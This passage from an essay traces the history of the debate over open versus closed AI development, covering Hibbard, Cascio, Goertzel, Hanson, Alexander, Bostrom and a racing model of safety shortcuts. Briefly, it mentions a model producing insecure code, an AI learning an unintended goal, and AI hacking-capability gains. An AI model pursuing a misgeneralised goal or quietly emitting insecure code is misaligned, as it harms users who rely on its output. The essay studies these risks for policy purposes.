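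Because the weights were public, CrowdStrike's researchers could run the model on their own computers and rule out the possibility that a filter added by DeepSeek was causing the insecure programs. A customer of DeepSeek's online service might have noticed the insecure programs, but could not have told whether the model or a filter was at fault. The researchers could also read the model's reasoning before it refused a request, and found that it had often planned the whole program first.

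No reader of DeepSeek's source code would have found this, but Hibbard's argument still holds in that outsiders found it once they had the right thing to examine. They could not establish the cause, however. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply with Chinese political rules might have unintentionally affected its programming, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check because the company has not published the training data.

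## Other early arguments for openness

When outsiders find a fault in an AI system, as CrowdStrike did, someone still has to act on it. Hibbard wanted governments to do so, and he valued openness partly because it would help them. Several others argued for sharing AI in the same decade but disagreed with him about government's role. Jamais Cascio thought openness would protect people better than government control could, and Ben Goertzel largely came to agree. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI projects to share their work because it would be profitable, and a group of machine-learning researchers wanted sharing so that they could check each other's results.

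### Cascio's debate with Bill Joy

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems warned that AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering could destroy civilisation. Joy called these technologies "knowledge-enabled" because misusing them requires information more than rare materials or a large factory. Cascio debated him that month, and later recalled in *Open the Future* (2004) that Joy compared such technologies with nuclear weapons and wanted an international authority to control their development from above.

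Cascio agreed that the technologies were dangerous and that they depended on knowledge, but he drew the opposite conclusion:

1. People who want to do harm will get hold of these technologies whatever the restrictions, because even moderately sophisticated groups can do advanced work.
2. Defences against them also depend on knowledge.
3. Far more people want to prevent harm than to cause it.
4. Knowledge grows faster the more widely it spreads, so publishing it helps the defenders more than the attackers.

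He added that bans drive research underground, into secretive agencies, political movements and corporations. His examples were the US National Security Agency, the agricultural company Monsanto and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. He also expected many readers to catch accidental flaws, as in open source software.

The last step requires more than a well-meaning majority. One person can release a disease that a million people cannot cure in time, so the outcome also depends on how long a defence takes and how much it costs. Cascio compared the new technologies to computer viruses, where defenders have an unusual advantage because a programmer can write a fix once and send copies to everyone. But he also had biological attacks in mind, and a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture.

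Cascio's most detailed example came from biology. Early in 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced that it would adapt its air-quality stations to detect some of the germs a terrorist might use. The computing needed to analyse the samples limited the number of stations and the variety of germs. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers, an idea he took from Folding@Home, whose volunteers let their machines simulate how proteins fold. Any biologist could then download the data and work on a countermeasure, while the government's laboratories carried on with their own research.

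Cascio was right about the computing power. In March 2020, when volunteers joined Folding@Home to study the coronavirus, their machines together passed 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which no supercomputer could then do. But the volunteers only lent their processors and did not have to understand proteins, so the example does not show that a large public can judge a dangerous technology. Biologists would have to make that judgment, and there are far fewer biologists than volunteers.

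Cascio thought treaties would fail because states compete for power. He argued that no country would risk falling behind its rivals in intelligent machines, whatever it had signed, and predicted that a "singularity gap" would frighten governments more than the "missile gap" of the early nuclear arms race. This is a good argument against Joy, but it applies equally to Cascio, because a government that will not give up a decisive lead by signing a ban will not give it up by publishing its designs either. Cascio did not need every country to take part, since he thought half-measures were better than none, but half-measures would miss the secret government projects that worried him.

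Cascio also asked governments to lift the limits they had put on academic publication after the attacks of September 2001, and to use open source software, above all in voting machines. He wanted them to put publicly funded research in the public domain and reform copyright and other intellectual property laws. These measures concern how the state handles information, and none would let an official stop a dangerous project. Hibbard wanted inspectors in the design teams, whereas Cascio relied on developers to open their own research and hoped that early successes would attract more participants and more influence over policy.

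### The open singularity

At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Cascio spoke less about terrorists and more about the people building AI. He had recently helped write a study of the possible futures of virtual worlds, digital maps, augmented reality and the recording of daily life. In the talk, which IEET published, he suggested that any of these could gradually produce intelligent machines. For example, players would want more convincing game characters, and people who recorded their whole lives would want an assistant to index the recordings. To do this well, the assistant might have to learn to think like its owner.

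Cascio's main premise was that software carries the choices and biases of the people who make it, often without their noticing. He applied this even to programs that evolve, where a computer generates many variants, keeps the best and repeats until nobody can follow the result. People still choose the goal and the test that decides which variants survive. This argument suits neural networks better than Hibbard's appeal to open designs, because readers can examine what the builders rewarded even when the code explains little. They may still miss something, since a machine can learn a goal other than the one its builders meant to reward, as in Yudkowsky's example of the mannequins.

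Cascio worried less about bias itself than about people's inability to see it. Builders might sincerely say that their machine had everyone's best interests in mind, but mean something by this that most people would reject. He concluded that trust depends on transparency and that transparency requires openness.

At a minimum, he proposed an "open access" singularity, in which people far outside the usual circle of technologists and philosophers would join the discussion early enough to affect it. He told his audience that talk of friendly AI would be meaningless if only the few hundred people in the room decided what the phrase meant. Ideally, the singularity would also be "open source", so that millions of people could examine the software and help write it, and it would reflect a wider range of interests.

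Cascio's minimum, a public discussion, is close to the public movement that Hibbard wanted. Hibbard proposed to reach decisions through elections and legislation, while Cascio admitted in his talk that perhaps nobody yet knew how to turn such a discussion into decisions. Cascio's ideal is further from Hibbard's proposal, because the public would shape the machine by working on it rather than by passing laws about it.

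Open-source development of AI is less democratic than it sounds, because people who can write AI software are a small and unrepresentative part of the public, and somebody has to decide which contributions to accept. Linus Torvalds, for example, has the last word on what goes into the official Linux kernel. A contributor who disagrees can copy the code and start a rival version, which works well enough for operating systems because both versions can coexist. But there may be no room for a rival version if the first super-intelligent machine is as powerful as many at the Summit expected.

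### OpenCog

In 2007, Goertzel's company Novamente was developing a proprietary AGI system and planned to put it into virtual worlds, as pets and other characters that users could teach. In an interview for UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), he said that the company was debating whether to launch an open toolkit called OpenCog. The toolkit would almost certainly include Novamente's way of representing knowledge and some of its learning methods. Other researchers could build on these, and Novamente could use some of their ideas.

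Goertzel told UgoTrade it was unclear whether open source would produce powerful AGI sooner, or whether it would make AGI safer and more beneficial. He said bad people could take the code and do as they liked with it, but more good people could work on security. Closed development offered no guarantee either, since small, secretive teams with good intentions had done plenty of damage in the past. Hibbard shared his concern about secretive teams but was far more confident in openness.

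Novamente went ahead with OpenCog. In February, the blog *GoodnessGenomics & Cell Recycling* (2008) posted an announcement that named Goertzel and David Hart, both of the Singularity Institute, as the project's managers. They invited volunteers to sign up, although they had not set a release date, and acknowledged that open source AGI raised serious ethical and social issues. In March they presented OpenCog at the same AGI-08 workshop as Hibbard's paper. They said it was meant to help people develop and test AGI that was powerful and responsible. The framework had a shared store of knowledge, a scheduler to run different mental processes, and a plug-in system that let researchers add their own methods of reasoning, perception or control. This design suited Goertzel's wish for a common base that many researchers could build on.

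Hart and Goertzel chose a copyleft licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License. Its conditions bind only those who distribute the program, so a company that changes it and runs it only on its own servers can keep the changes secret. An AGI could make its owner rich or powerful without leaving those servers. The licence therefore could not guarantee the transparency that Hibbard wanted.

The Singularity Institute began funding OpenCog in January 2008, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, and Google paid eleven students to write code for it and related projects that summer. The institute funded OpenCog even though Goertzel disagreed with its arguments about the need for Friendly AI, as the Alignment Forum's entry on him notes. Hibbard had hoped that the sponsorship meant the institute was softening its position, but Yudkowsky's post *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008)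 suggests that the institute wanted credibility with people who would not support an organisation that wrote no code. Yudkowsky complained that funding OpenCog had made no difference to them.

The institute later stopped supporting OpenCog, which then received money from the Hong Kong government and the robot maker Hanson Robotics, among others. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), opening the code attracted a community of contributors. One of them, Linas Vepstas, wrote a tool for finding patterns in the knowledge store, and the tool grew into a programming system of its own. But OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well. When two developers connected it to Torch, an open source library for neural networks, OpenCog was much slower than Torch. Around 2020 the developers decided to rebuild OpenCog almost from scratch under the name Hyperon. The new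 system keeps its programs in the same network as its knowledge, so it can examine and rewrite them.

Goertzel also had a long-standing political reason for wanting decentralised AI. He recalled in the same paper that in the 1990s he had wanted to keep early AGIs away from "centralized entities with narrow goals". In 1995 he posted a web page announcing that he would one day run for US president as a "decentralizationist", though he was still too young for the office. Decentralisation later became central to his work on SingularityNET.

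In another paper titled *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel (2025) presented the new system at that year's AGI conference in Reykjavik as a practical path to beneficial AGI. On 13 November 2025, nearly eighteen years after the first announcement, the ASI Alliance, a partnership between SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS, released an early "Alpha 1" version of Hyperon in Lisbon. The alliance also released a test version of a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain) that would let independent AI systems work together. It promised that no single company would be in control. Goertzel acknowledged that the framework still needed work.

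The same announcement stated that the most powerful AI was behind closed doors at a handful of big technology companies. So Goertzel's open project, OpenCog, did not reach powerful AI sooner. But it had far less money than those companies and took a different technical approach, so its openness may have had little to do with the result. OpenCog's history also doesn't show whether an open AGI would be safer, because it never became powerful enough to be very dangerous.

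### Hanson's economic forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected AI projects to share their work without anyone campaigning for it. He gave his reasons in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson distinguished between two dangers. The winners of a race to build AI might mistreat the losers, or the machines might rebel against their makers. Yudkowsky immediately replied that he was mainly concerned about the machines. Hibbard worried at least as much about the winners.

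Hanson thought competitors could protect themselves from each other without a regulator. They could exchange information, agree to cooperate, or buy shares in each other so that each would profit if another won. He took the last idea from *Imperial*, a board game about bankers during the First World War, in which a player whose country is threatened can buy control of the attacker instead of fighting it. Hanson also expected leaks and common standards to narrow the gap between competitors, even if nobody intended it.

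The companion post *Shared AI Wins* explains why Hanson thought standards would be so important. New technologies start in many forms (some early cars ran on steam) and then converge on a few. Developers who keep to unusual standards fall behind because they cannot use other people's improvements. Hanson thought that AI would need a good architecture and a vast amount of content, including both facts and whatever helps a mind notice what is important. Nobody could produce all this alone, so he expected groups that shared it to usually beat loners who started from scratch. His example was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense in a form that computers can use.

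Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could trade content. He argued that if two systems with different designs both learned about apples, each would store the idea in its own form, and neither could use the other's. He pointed out that AI researchers rarely imported ready-made knowledge. Hanson replied that visionaries always take incompatible approaches, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards. When they debated again in 2011, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes among their own members but not with other species. Hanson compared them to the cities of the Industrial Revolution. Edinburgh gained from being early but did not take over the world, because it needed the wider economy and other places could copy it.

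The sharing Hanson described can be private, since companies can license content to each other and agree on standards without telling anybody else. If he was right, Hibbard had less reason to fear that a single group would dominate, but the public would not necessarily know more about AI or have more control over it. Twenty companies that shared everything among themselves could still own all the machines that replaced human workers.

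His forecast has had mixed success. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, counts Cyc against him. He had also called it "pure fantasy" that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and language models are much closer to that than to Cyc. But these models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so he was right that AI would need to inherit what people already know. Most developers also converged on one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. However, they usually train new models from scratch instead of trading what the old ones have learned, and the most open developers have not overtaken the closed ones.

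Hanson thought wider regulation might be justified if a machine could be extremely destructive, because a project might then gain more from success than it would lose from a disaster that fell mostly on other people. But he considered overconfidence a more likely cause of disaster. He suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, might correct it by producing a forecast that project leaders would believe.

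### Code as part of a scientific result

*The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007) had a more modest purpose, which was to persuade scientists to publish their programs along with their papers. Its sixteen authors included Yann LeCun, who later led AI research at Facebook. The paper came out five months before Hibbard's talk in Memphis and does not discuss super-intelligent machines or who should control them.

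They complained that journals accepted papers without enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiments. When a researcher asked authors in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* whether others could have the systems they had described, about a third said no. One team had recently failed to reproduce another's results, and the original authors blamed the difference on the operating system. Researchers could also make a new method look better than it was without meaning to cheat, for instance by restarting it with different random numbers whenever it went wrong. Publishing the code would reveal such problems.

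Sharing would also help researchers combine advances. Sonnenburg and colleagues listed ten improvements to kernel methods, then a popular family of learning algorithms, and knew of no publication that showed how more than three of them worked together. They admitted that it was extremely difficult to get hard evidence on whether open source software was better than closed, and said they were arguing on moral, ethical and social grounds.

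Unlike Hibbard, they examined why people who could publish their code did not do so. Scientific careers depend on citations, and software earned few. One well-known method had 766 citations, while the program for using it had 78. Researchers in bioinformatics did cite published descriptions of programs, and the description of a single version of BLAST, a program that compares genetic sequences, had 20,540 citations. They therefore proposed that the journal review software and publish it with a description of up to four pages, which other researchers could cite. This would reward the programmer and ensure that somebody competent looked at the program, neither of which Hibbard's proposal provided for.

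The paper also explains that, under the standard definition, an open source licence cannot exclude any person, group or field of activity. A developer therefore cannot use one to keep a program away from advertisers or armies. If society wants to restrict how people use the program, it will have to do so by law. This favours Hibbard's combination of openness and regulation over openness alone.

The journal adopted the proposal, and open source tools became normal in machine learning. Torch, one of the toolkits the paper mentions, was the forerunner of PyTorch, which researchers have used to build many of the large neural networks since. But companies can build closed models with open tools, and the public learns little about those models from the tools. Shared software has also sped up research, as Sonnenburg and colleagues hoped, but Hibbard was counting on gradual progress to give democratic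 governments time to respond.

### With the state or without it

Hibbard, Cascio and Goertzel all wanted to keep a small elite from controlling AI, but they viewed government differently. Hibbard expected government to regulate what machines value, and he thought open designs would help voters and inspectors. Cascio thought bureaucracies were too slow and too afraid of blame, and that a large network of informed people would regulate AI better. Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued in 2012 that a ban on AGI would fail, and Goertzel later worked on systems that no central authority could own.

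If an open project turned out to be dangerous and its builders refused to stop, an inspector could close it under Hibbard's scheme. Cascio's proposal would let critics publish the flaw and prepare defences, but not force the builders to act. A decentralised network of the kind Goertzel favours might have no particular operator for an inspector to approach, so the more Goertzel's approach succeeded, the harder Hibbard's would be to enforce.

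Cascio and Goertzel have the stronger argument if the state itself is the danger. A government with the power to close AI projects could close every project except its own. Hibbard's later essays show that he also came to fear government surveillance. But openness without any power to stop a project works only if people can build defences quickly enough, and Cascio did not show that they could.

| Author | What to open | Benefit claimed | View of government |
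|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard, 2008 | The design and source code of super-human AI | Less corruption, fewer errors, more political cooperation | It should regulate AI, and openness will help |
| Cascio, 2004 | Knowledge of how dangerous technologies work | Defenders learn faster than attackers | It should open its own software and research; central control will fail |
| Cascio, 2007 | Public discussion at least, and preferably the software | People can see the builders' biases, and more interests count | Decisions should be democratic, by means still to be found |
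| Goertzel, from 2007 | A framework for building AGI, and later the network that runs it | More researchers can contribute, and no single company is in charge | Bans will fail; decentralised control is better |
| Hanson, 2008 | Standards and content, perhaps only among the projects themselves | Faster improvement and a smaller gap between winners and losers | There may be grounds for regulation, but markets might work better |
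| Sonnenburg and colleagues, 2007 | The code and data behind research papers | Results that others can reproduce, and faster progress | No position on regulating AI |

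## Misuse, secrecy and the pace of AI progress

In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard raised an objection to his own proposal. Anyone who can inspect a published design for faults can also try to build it, and he accepted that malicious or incompetent people might build harmful machines this way. He offered four replies, each of which depends on an assumption about how AI will develop or who will control it.

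### Hibbard's four replies

He argued first that competent people with good intentions should outcompete the rest, and that their machines could then stop the bad ones. This requires careful builders to be faster than careless ones, even though care takes time. Defence also has to be practical, because finishing first gains a careful builder little if somebody else's machine can do irreparable damage a month later. Cascio's argument that openness helps defenders more than attackers relied on the same assumption. Hibbard did have a reason to think that AI would be good at this kind of policing, since its owners could use it to prevent other people from developing AI. But whoever developed AI first would have that power, whether their intentions were good or bad.

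Hibbard then answered those who feared a hard takeoff. He expected progress to stay gradual up to human-level AI, giving the public plenty of time to get used to less capable machines, such as household robots and computers they could talk to. Living with these machines would start people thinking about what was coming. Hibbard believed that many politicians already knew what was coming but kept quiet for fear of alienating voters. He also expected a long delay after human-level AI, because a brain has to learn intelligent behaviour by interacting with the world.

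That last point is truer of people than of machines. Every child must learn to speak from scratch, but once one program has learned something, its owner can copy it onto a million computers, so learning time delays only the first machine of each kind. Gradual progress can also be fast, and Hibbard needed it to be slow enough for legislatures, which take years to pass a law, to keep up.

His third reply was that democratic governments control far more technological resources than any other institution, so they would win a race based on an open design if they had time to respond. He thought AI would very probably appear first in a liberal democracy, where an informed public could keep the government's intentions good. This has some logic, because if everyone has the same design, whoever has the most computers should win. But a government that could win the race may not enter it, so Hibbard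 had to assume that democratic governments would build advanced AI themselves, or take charge of those who did, and that their voters would want it to benefit everybody.

Finally, he rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, where keeping the details secret had arguably benefited humanity. An elite that used such weapons would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy, but using super-intelligent AI selfishly would only make it more powerful.

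Hibbard's reply shows that secrecy about AI does a kind of harm that secrecy about bombs does not, but it doesn't show that publishing AI is any safer. Governments hide bomb designs mainly to keep them from other people, and Hibbard doesn't address the risk from those people. If a small group could do as much harm with a published AI as with a published virus, society would have to worry about that group as well as the elite. Hibbard also assumes that publication weakens the elite, but if running the AI takes a computer worth billions of dollars, a citizen who has read the design still can't run it.

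Nuclear history is not strong evidence that secrecy works either. Soviet spies copied the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Since then, the difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium has probably held countries back more than ignorance of how a bomb works. It is an open question whether AI development depends on anything as hard to obtain.

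### The case for secrecy

Yudkowsky's early reasons for keeping AI closed were practical and did not concern misuse. In July 2001 a correspondent asked why the Singularity Institute did not put its project on SourceForge, a website for collaborating on open source software. Yudkowsky (2001), in *question for the singularity institute people*, replied that he had planned on open source but changed his mind after reading Eric Raymond. He argued that open source works best when people already understand what they are making, as with Linux, which was not the first system of its kind. An open source project is also hard to start without a running program that does something impressive, and a general intelligence might not do that until somebody had written a great deal of code. Finally, open source suits loosely connected volunteers, whereas he thought AI would need a very close team. He was still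 willing to publish tools.

These three difficulties are reasons an open project might fail, not reasons to keep a successful one secret. Companies that now release open weights avoid all three by training the model in a closed team and publishing it when it works.

By 2011 the worry had shifted to secrecy. A contributor to the online discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* wrote that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI, and listed "the policies of secrecy" among the institute's big problems. Supporters of secrecy argued that people who can read source code can also run it. If a project published a nearly ready AGI, many groups would decide separately whether it was safe to launch, and the hastiest group would determine whether it was launched.

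Hibbard called for many readers, but by the same arithmetic that supports his call, sharing a design with more groups raises the chance that one of them will launch it too soon. If twenty groups hold the design and each independently has a 5% chance of launching it too soon, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

Defenders of openness replied that it stops any one organisation from getting far ahead, and that if an open project behaves badly, other people can copy the code and run an ethical version. But an ethical copy does not protect anyone from the original unless the copy is strong enough to fight it. One compromise was to let trusted people study the code at a site they could not remove it from. This would provide some of the benefit of outside readers, but spies would also know where to look.

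Goertzel and Pitt compared open and closed AGI development in 2012 and preferred the open approach, but called this an intuition and admitted that there were good arguments for the closed one. They distrusted any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone, even if its members are saints. Somebody may corrupt such a group's leaders or take its work by force, or a member may defect after a quarrel or for personal gain, so malevolent people could get hold of a closed AGI too.

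Goertzel and Pitt weighed this against the risk that terrorists might copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. They noted that terrorist groups make little use of dangerous knowledge, even though there are many such groups and a lot of this knowledge is already public. People who join these groups can seldom turn published research into working technology. Goertzel and Pitt said that nobody could estimate how much safety this provides.

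Terrorists' lack of engineering skill might no longer offer protection if a published AI can supply that skill. Their past failures are therefore better evidence about the risk of publishing a design, which takes skill to build, than about the risk of publishing a finished system.

Goertzel and Pitt were also less hopeful than Hibbard about detecting violations. Countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, but they would find it much harder to discover a violation of an AGI agreement. An international ban that some ignored might be worse than none, because it would move the work from cooperative countries to "rogue nations". They advised building AGI soon, before computing infrastructure became so powerful that people with little interest in ethics could build it by brute force. The methods behind today's leading models relied far more on huge amounts of computing than OpenCog did.

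### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The argument reached a much larger audience in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that its AI would be open source and usable by everyone. Asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, he gave nearly the same answer Hibbard had first given. He said that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor.

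In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) argued that carelessness was a greater danger than deliberate misuse, because anyone able to use a super-intelligent machine for any purpose would already have solved the harder problem of controlling it. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, because testing takes years. The hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good published his design while he was still testing it, Dr. Amoral could download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world would set the pace.

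Alexander illustrated this with a story about the atomic bomb. Some members of the elite in 1920 fear that one country will monopolise it, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from parts of a Model T Ford, and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the world, and within a week the whole world is destroyed.

He also asked what openness was supposed to prevent. If AI improved slowly, he reasoned, openness would be unnecessary because the government could see a company becoming too powerful and regulate it or break it up. If AI improved so fast that a company could defeat the government before anyone reacted, the effect of openness would depend on how hard the machine was to control. If nobody could control it, it would hardly matter who had it. If controlling it were easy, Dr. Evil would be a serious danger, and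 publishing the design would help him.

The part about slow progress is weaker than the rest because it requires a government that wants to restrain powerful companies and knows enough to do it, and Hibbard doubted both.

Three months later, Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander's essay in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He and several colleagues had just launched a petition for transparency, and some critics had referred them to the essay. Hibbard's main argument was that the first human-level AI would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could supply it, and that the winner of the race would already be using it fairly efficiently, so neither the hardware nor its efficiency could suddenly improve much. He also argued that intelligence depends on knowledge, and that a machine can gain knowledge only so fast because it has to interact with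 the world.

Dr. Amoral would therefore have the plans but would struggle to hide the computer. Governments would use AI to find his project, and would stop it because the public demanded transparency. A bomb made from Model T parts is frightening because so many people could afford a Model T, but Hibbard did think AI had something like uranium, in the form of a computer that was hard to hide.

Goertzel and Pitt thought secret projects would be nearly impossible to monitor. The difficulty depends a lot on how big a computer such a project needs. Officials can find a building that uses as much electricity as a town, but Hibbard's inspectors would have to go inside to learn whether it is training a dangerous AI or recommending films.

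Hibbard also argued from anatomy. Mammal brains differ in volume by four orders of magnitude, but the number of steps needed to cross the network of neurons stays at about 2.6, because larger brains have more connections per neuron. In a randomly wired network of n neurons with k connections each, the number of steps is roughly log n / log k. To hold it at 2.6, k must grow as n<sup>1/2.6</sup>. Ten times as many neurons would then need about 2.4 times as many connections each, or 24 times as many connections in total. The extra connections would make growth more difficult but would hardly prevent it, and a computer does not have to be wired like a brain.

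Alexander had supposed that slow progress would give the world many AIs of roughly equal power. Hibbard expected only a few, because they would be expensive and a successful AI would earn money its owner could spend on making it more intelligent. In his earlier *SIAI critique* he had written that the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He now said he feared social manipulation more than any other outcome, and asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was really good.

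The argument from scarce computers is stronger than the hope that good AIs will contain bad ones, but it also limits what openness can achieve. If only a few institutions can build the machine, neither Dr. Amoral nor ordinary people could use a published design to build their own. Publishing the design would mostly help outsiders monitor those institutions, and they could do some of that without it.

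Goertzel (2016) replied to the same critics in *Transparent AGI*, four days after Hibbard. He granted that a finished AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group than with everyone, but argued that people have to choose between open and closed development long before then, and that the choice affects what they build. He expected an open project to produce a more reliable and beneficial AGI, because many different people would work on it and no company's goals would narrow their attention. He thought openness would probably make it more likely that nasty people would get an AGI, but less likely that one would go wrong in the hands of well-meaning people or people with narrow commercial or military aims.

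Comparing all three dangers is better than considering only the first, though Goertzel had no figures for any of them. He also said secrecy would be reasonable if AGI depended on one simple trick, which a trustworthy group could keep to itself. But the secrets would leak if AGI needed many parts and years of improvement, since employees of big companies often change jobs.

### How openness changes the race

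The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* informed much of Alexander's essay, examined openness in more detail. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals, and considers the effects of each. Bostrom considered both the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

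His chief objection to publishing code and science was that it would make the race closer. If everybody has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in their computers and data. If an AI needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise complete, a developer with a one-year lead has time to do it, but one with a two-month lead may have to let somebody less careful go first. The same problem arises if the safety measures make the AI run more slowly.

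Bostrom doubted that a large number of AIs would protect humanity by keeping each other in check. Competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same published design might also share the same fault.

Openness looked better for the political problem, because a single developer would be less likely to monopolise the benefits. But Bostrom showed that openness could also favour a very small group. Suppose building an AI takes several key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any particular one in the time available. Ten researchers working together then have a 63% chance, 6.6 times as high. If three ideas are missing and everyone works in secret, the team is 6.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 290, times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If other people have published two of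 the three, the team is only 6.6 times as likely to find the last.

Hibbard believed that governments would win a race based on an open design. They might if computing power were the bottleneck, since they can buy more of it than anyone else. If the bottleneck were one last idea, openness would remove much of the advantage of being big. Bostrom also pointed out that openness about code spreads AI development across many groups and countries, which makes it harder for a government to take control of it, while openness about capabilities makes this easier by showing officials when and where to step in. On this analysis, the open code Hibbard wanted makes the public control he also wanted harder to achieve.

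Bostrom did not favour secrecy in general. He thought openness about safety methods was clearly good, and openness about goals mostly good. Outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because builders can more easily fool themselves about whether a machine is safe than about whether it works. He also thought that publishing code early might do little harm, since the ideas would have spread anyway before they became dangerous. But if a developer can return to secrecy when it matters, its early openness does not commit it to sharing anything later. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that the AI safety community disagreed.

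In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow OpenAI founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." The public learned of this only when OpenAI published the emails in 2024.

### Two teams and what they know

Knowing how well a rival is doing can make a race more dangerous even if nobody publishes a design. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model to study this. It works as follows:

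1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with taking risks.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, so skimping on safety helps a team to win.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
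5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks its rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

When two teams compete with μ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level s and each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by about one point, and winning is worth s. The cut also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. A team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as s is above one half, so both teams stop at one half, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

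If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level, s, at half that capability. The more capable team then wins. The two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the higher one is two thirds on average, so the winner's safety level is one third on average and the chance of disaster is 67%.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows, so with a lead of 0.3 it chooses a safety of 0.3. The rival could catch up only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster if it won. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by one third on average, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

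The formulas in the paper give these results for other cases:

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But real developers test their own models, so the more practical question is whether they should also know about each other's. Knowing makes a disaster more likely in the second row, where capability matters a lot and the teams are bitter rivals, but less likely in the third row, where capability matters less and the teams dislike each other less.

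The model covers knowledge of how capable the teams are, but not the publication of designs. Nobody in it learns how to build an AI, so it cannot directly show whether Hibbard's proposal is dangerous. Bostrom makes this distinction in a note and cites the model only against openness about capabilities.

Publishing designs would also bring the teams' capabilities closer together, which is roughly like lowering μ, and let more teams enter. Both usually increase the danger. But publication might also reduce enmity, e, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries for that purpose. Suppose publication halves μ from 2 to 1 and e from 1 to 0.5. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the two effects cancel exactly and the risk stays at 42%, but if each team knows only its own, the risk rises from 33% to 56%.

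The model also includes only the teams, not the voters and officials who Hibbard wanted to be able to use transparency to make the builders behave.

### Public use and private leaders

Hibbard's forecast about visible progress has held up well. The public has had machines that can hold a conversation for years, though no one has yet built a super-intelligent one, and these machines have led to political debate and laws. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, more than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, which is close to the personal relations Hibbard predicted. There has been no hard takeoff, although progress so far cannot rule one out later.

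He was less accurate in predicting that there would be plenty of time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the gains in hacking ability from two models released that April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest since AISI began testing. International warnings followed. Progress was visible, but defenders had to react within months.

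Democratic governments have mostly not entered the race to build advanced AI. AISI examines models that others make, and private companies built all the leading ones it tested. Goertzel had noticed as early as 2016 that big technology companies were far ahead of secret government laboratories. Hibbard was wrong about who would build advanced AI, but he may yet be right about who has the final say, because governments can still regulate these companies.

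Hibbard expected democracies to lead in AI and imagined them publishing their designs, with an informed public watching over the work. Democracies have kept the lead only in closed models. Companies from China, which does not hold free elections, now supply much of the most powerful AI that anyone can download, and two of them, Z.ai and DeepSeek, made the strongest open-weight models in AISI's tests. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

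### How far behind the open models are

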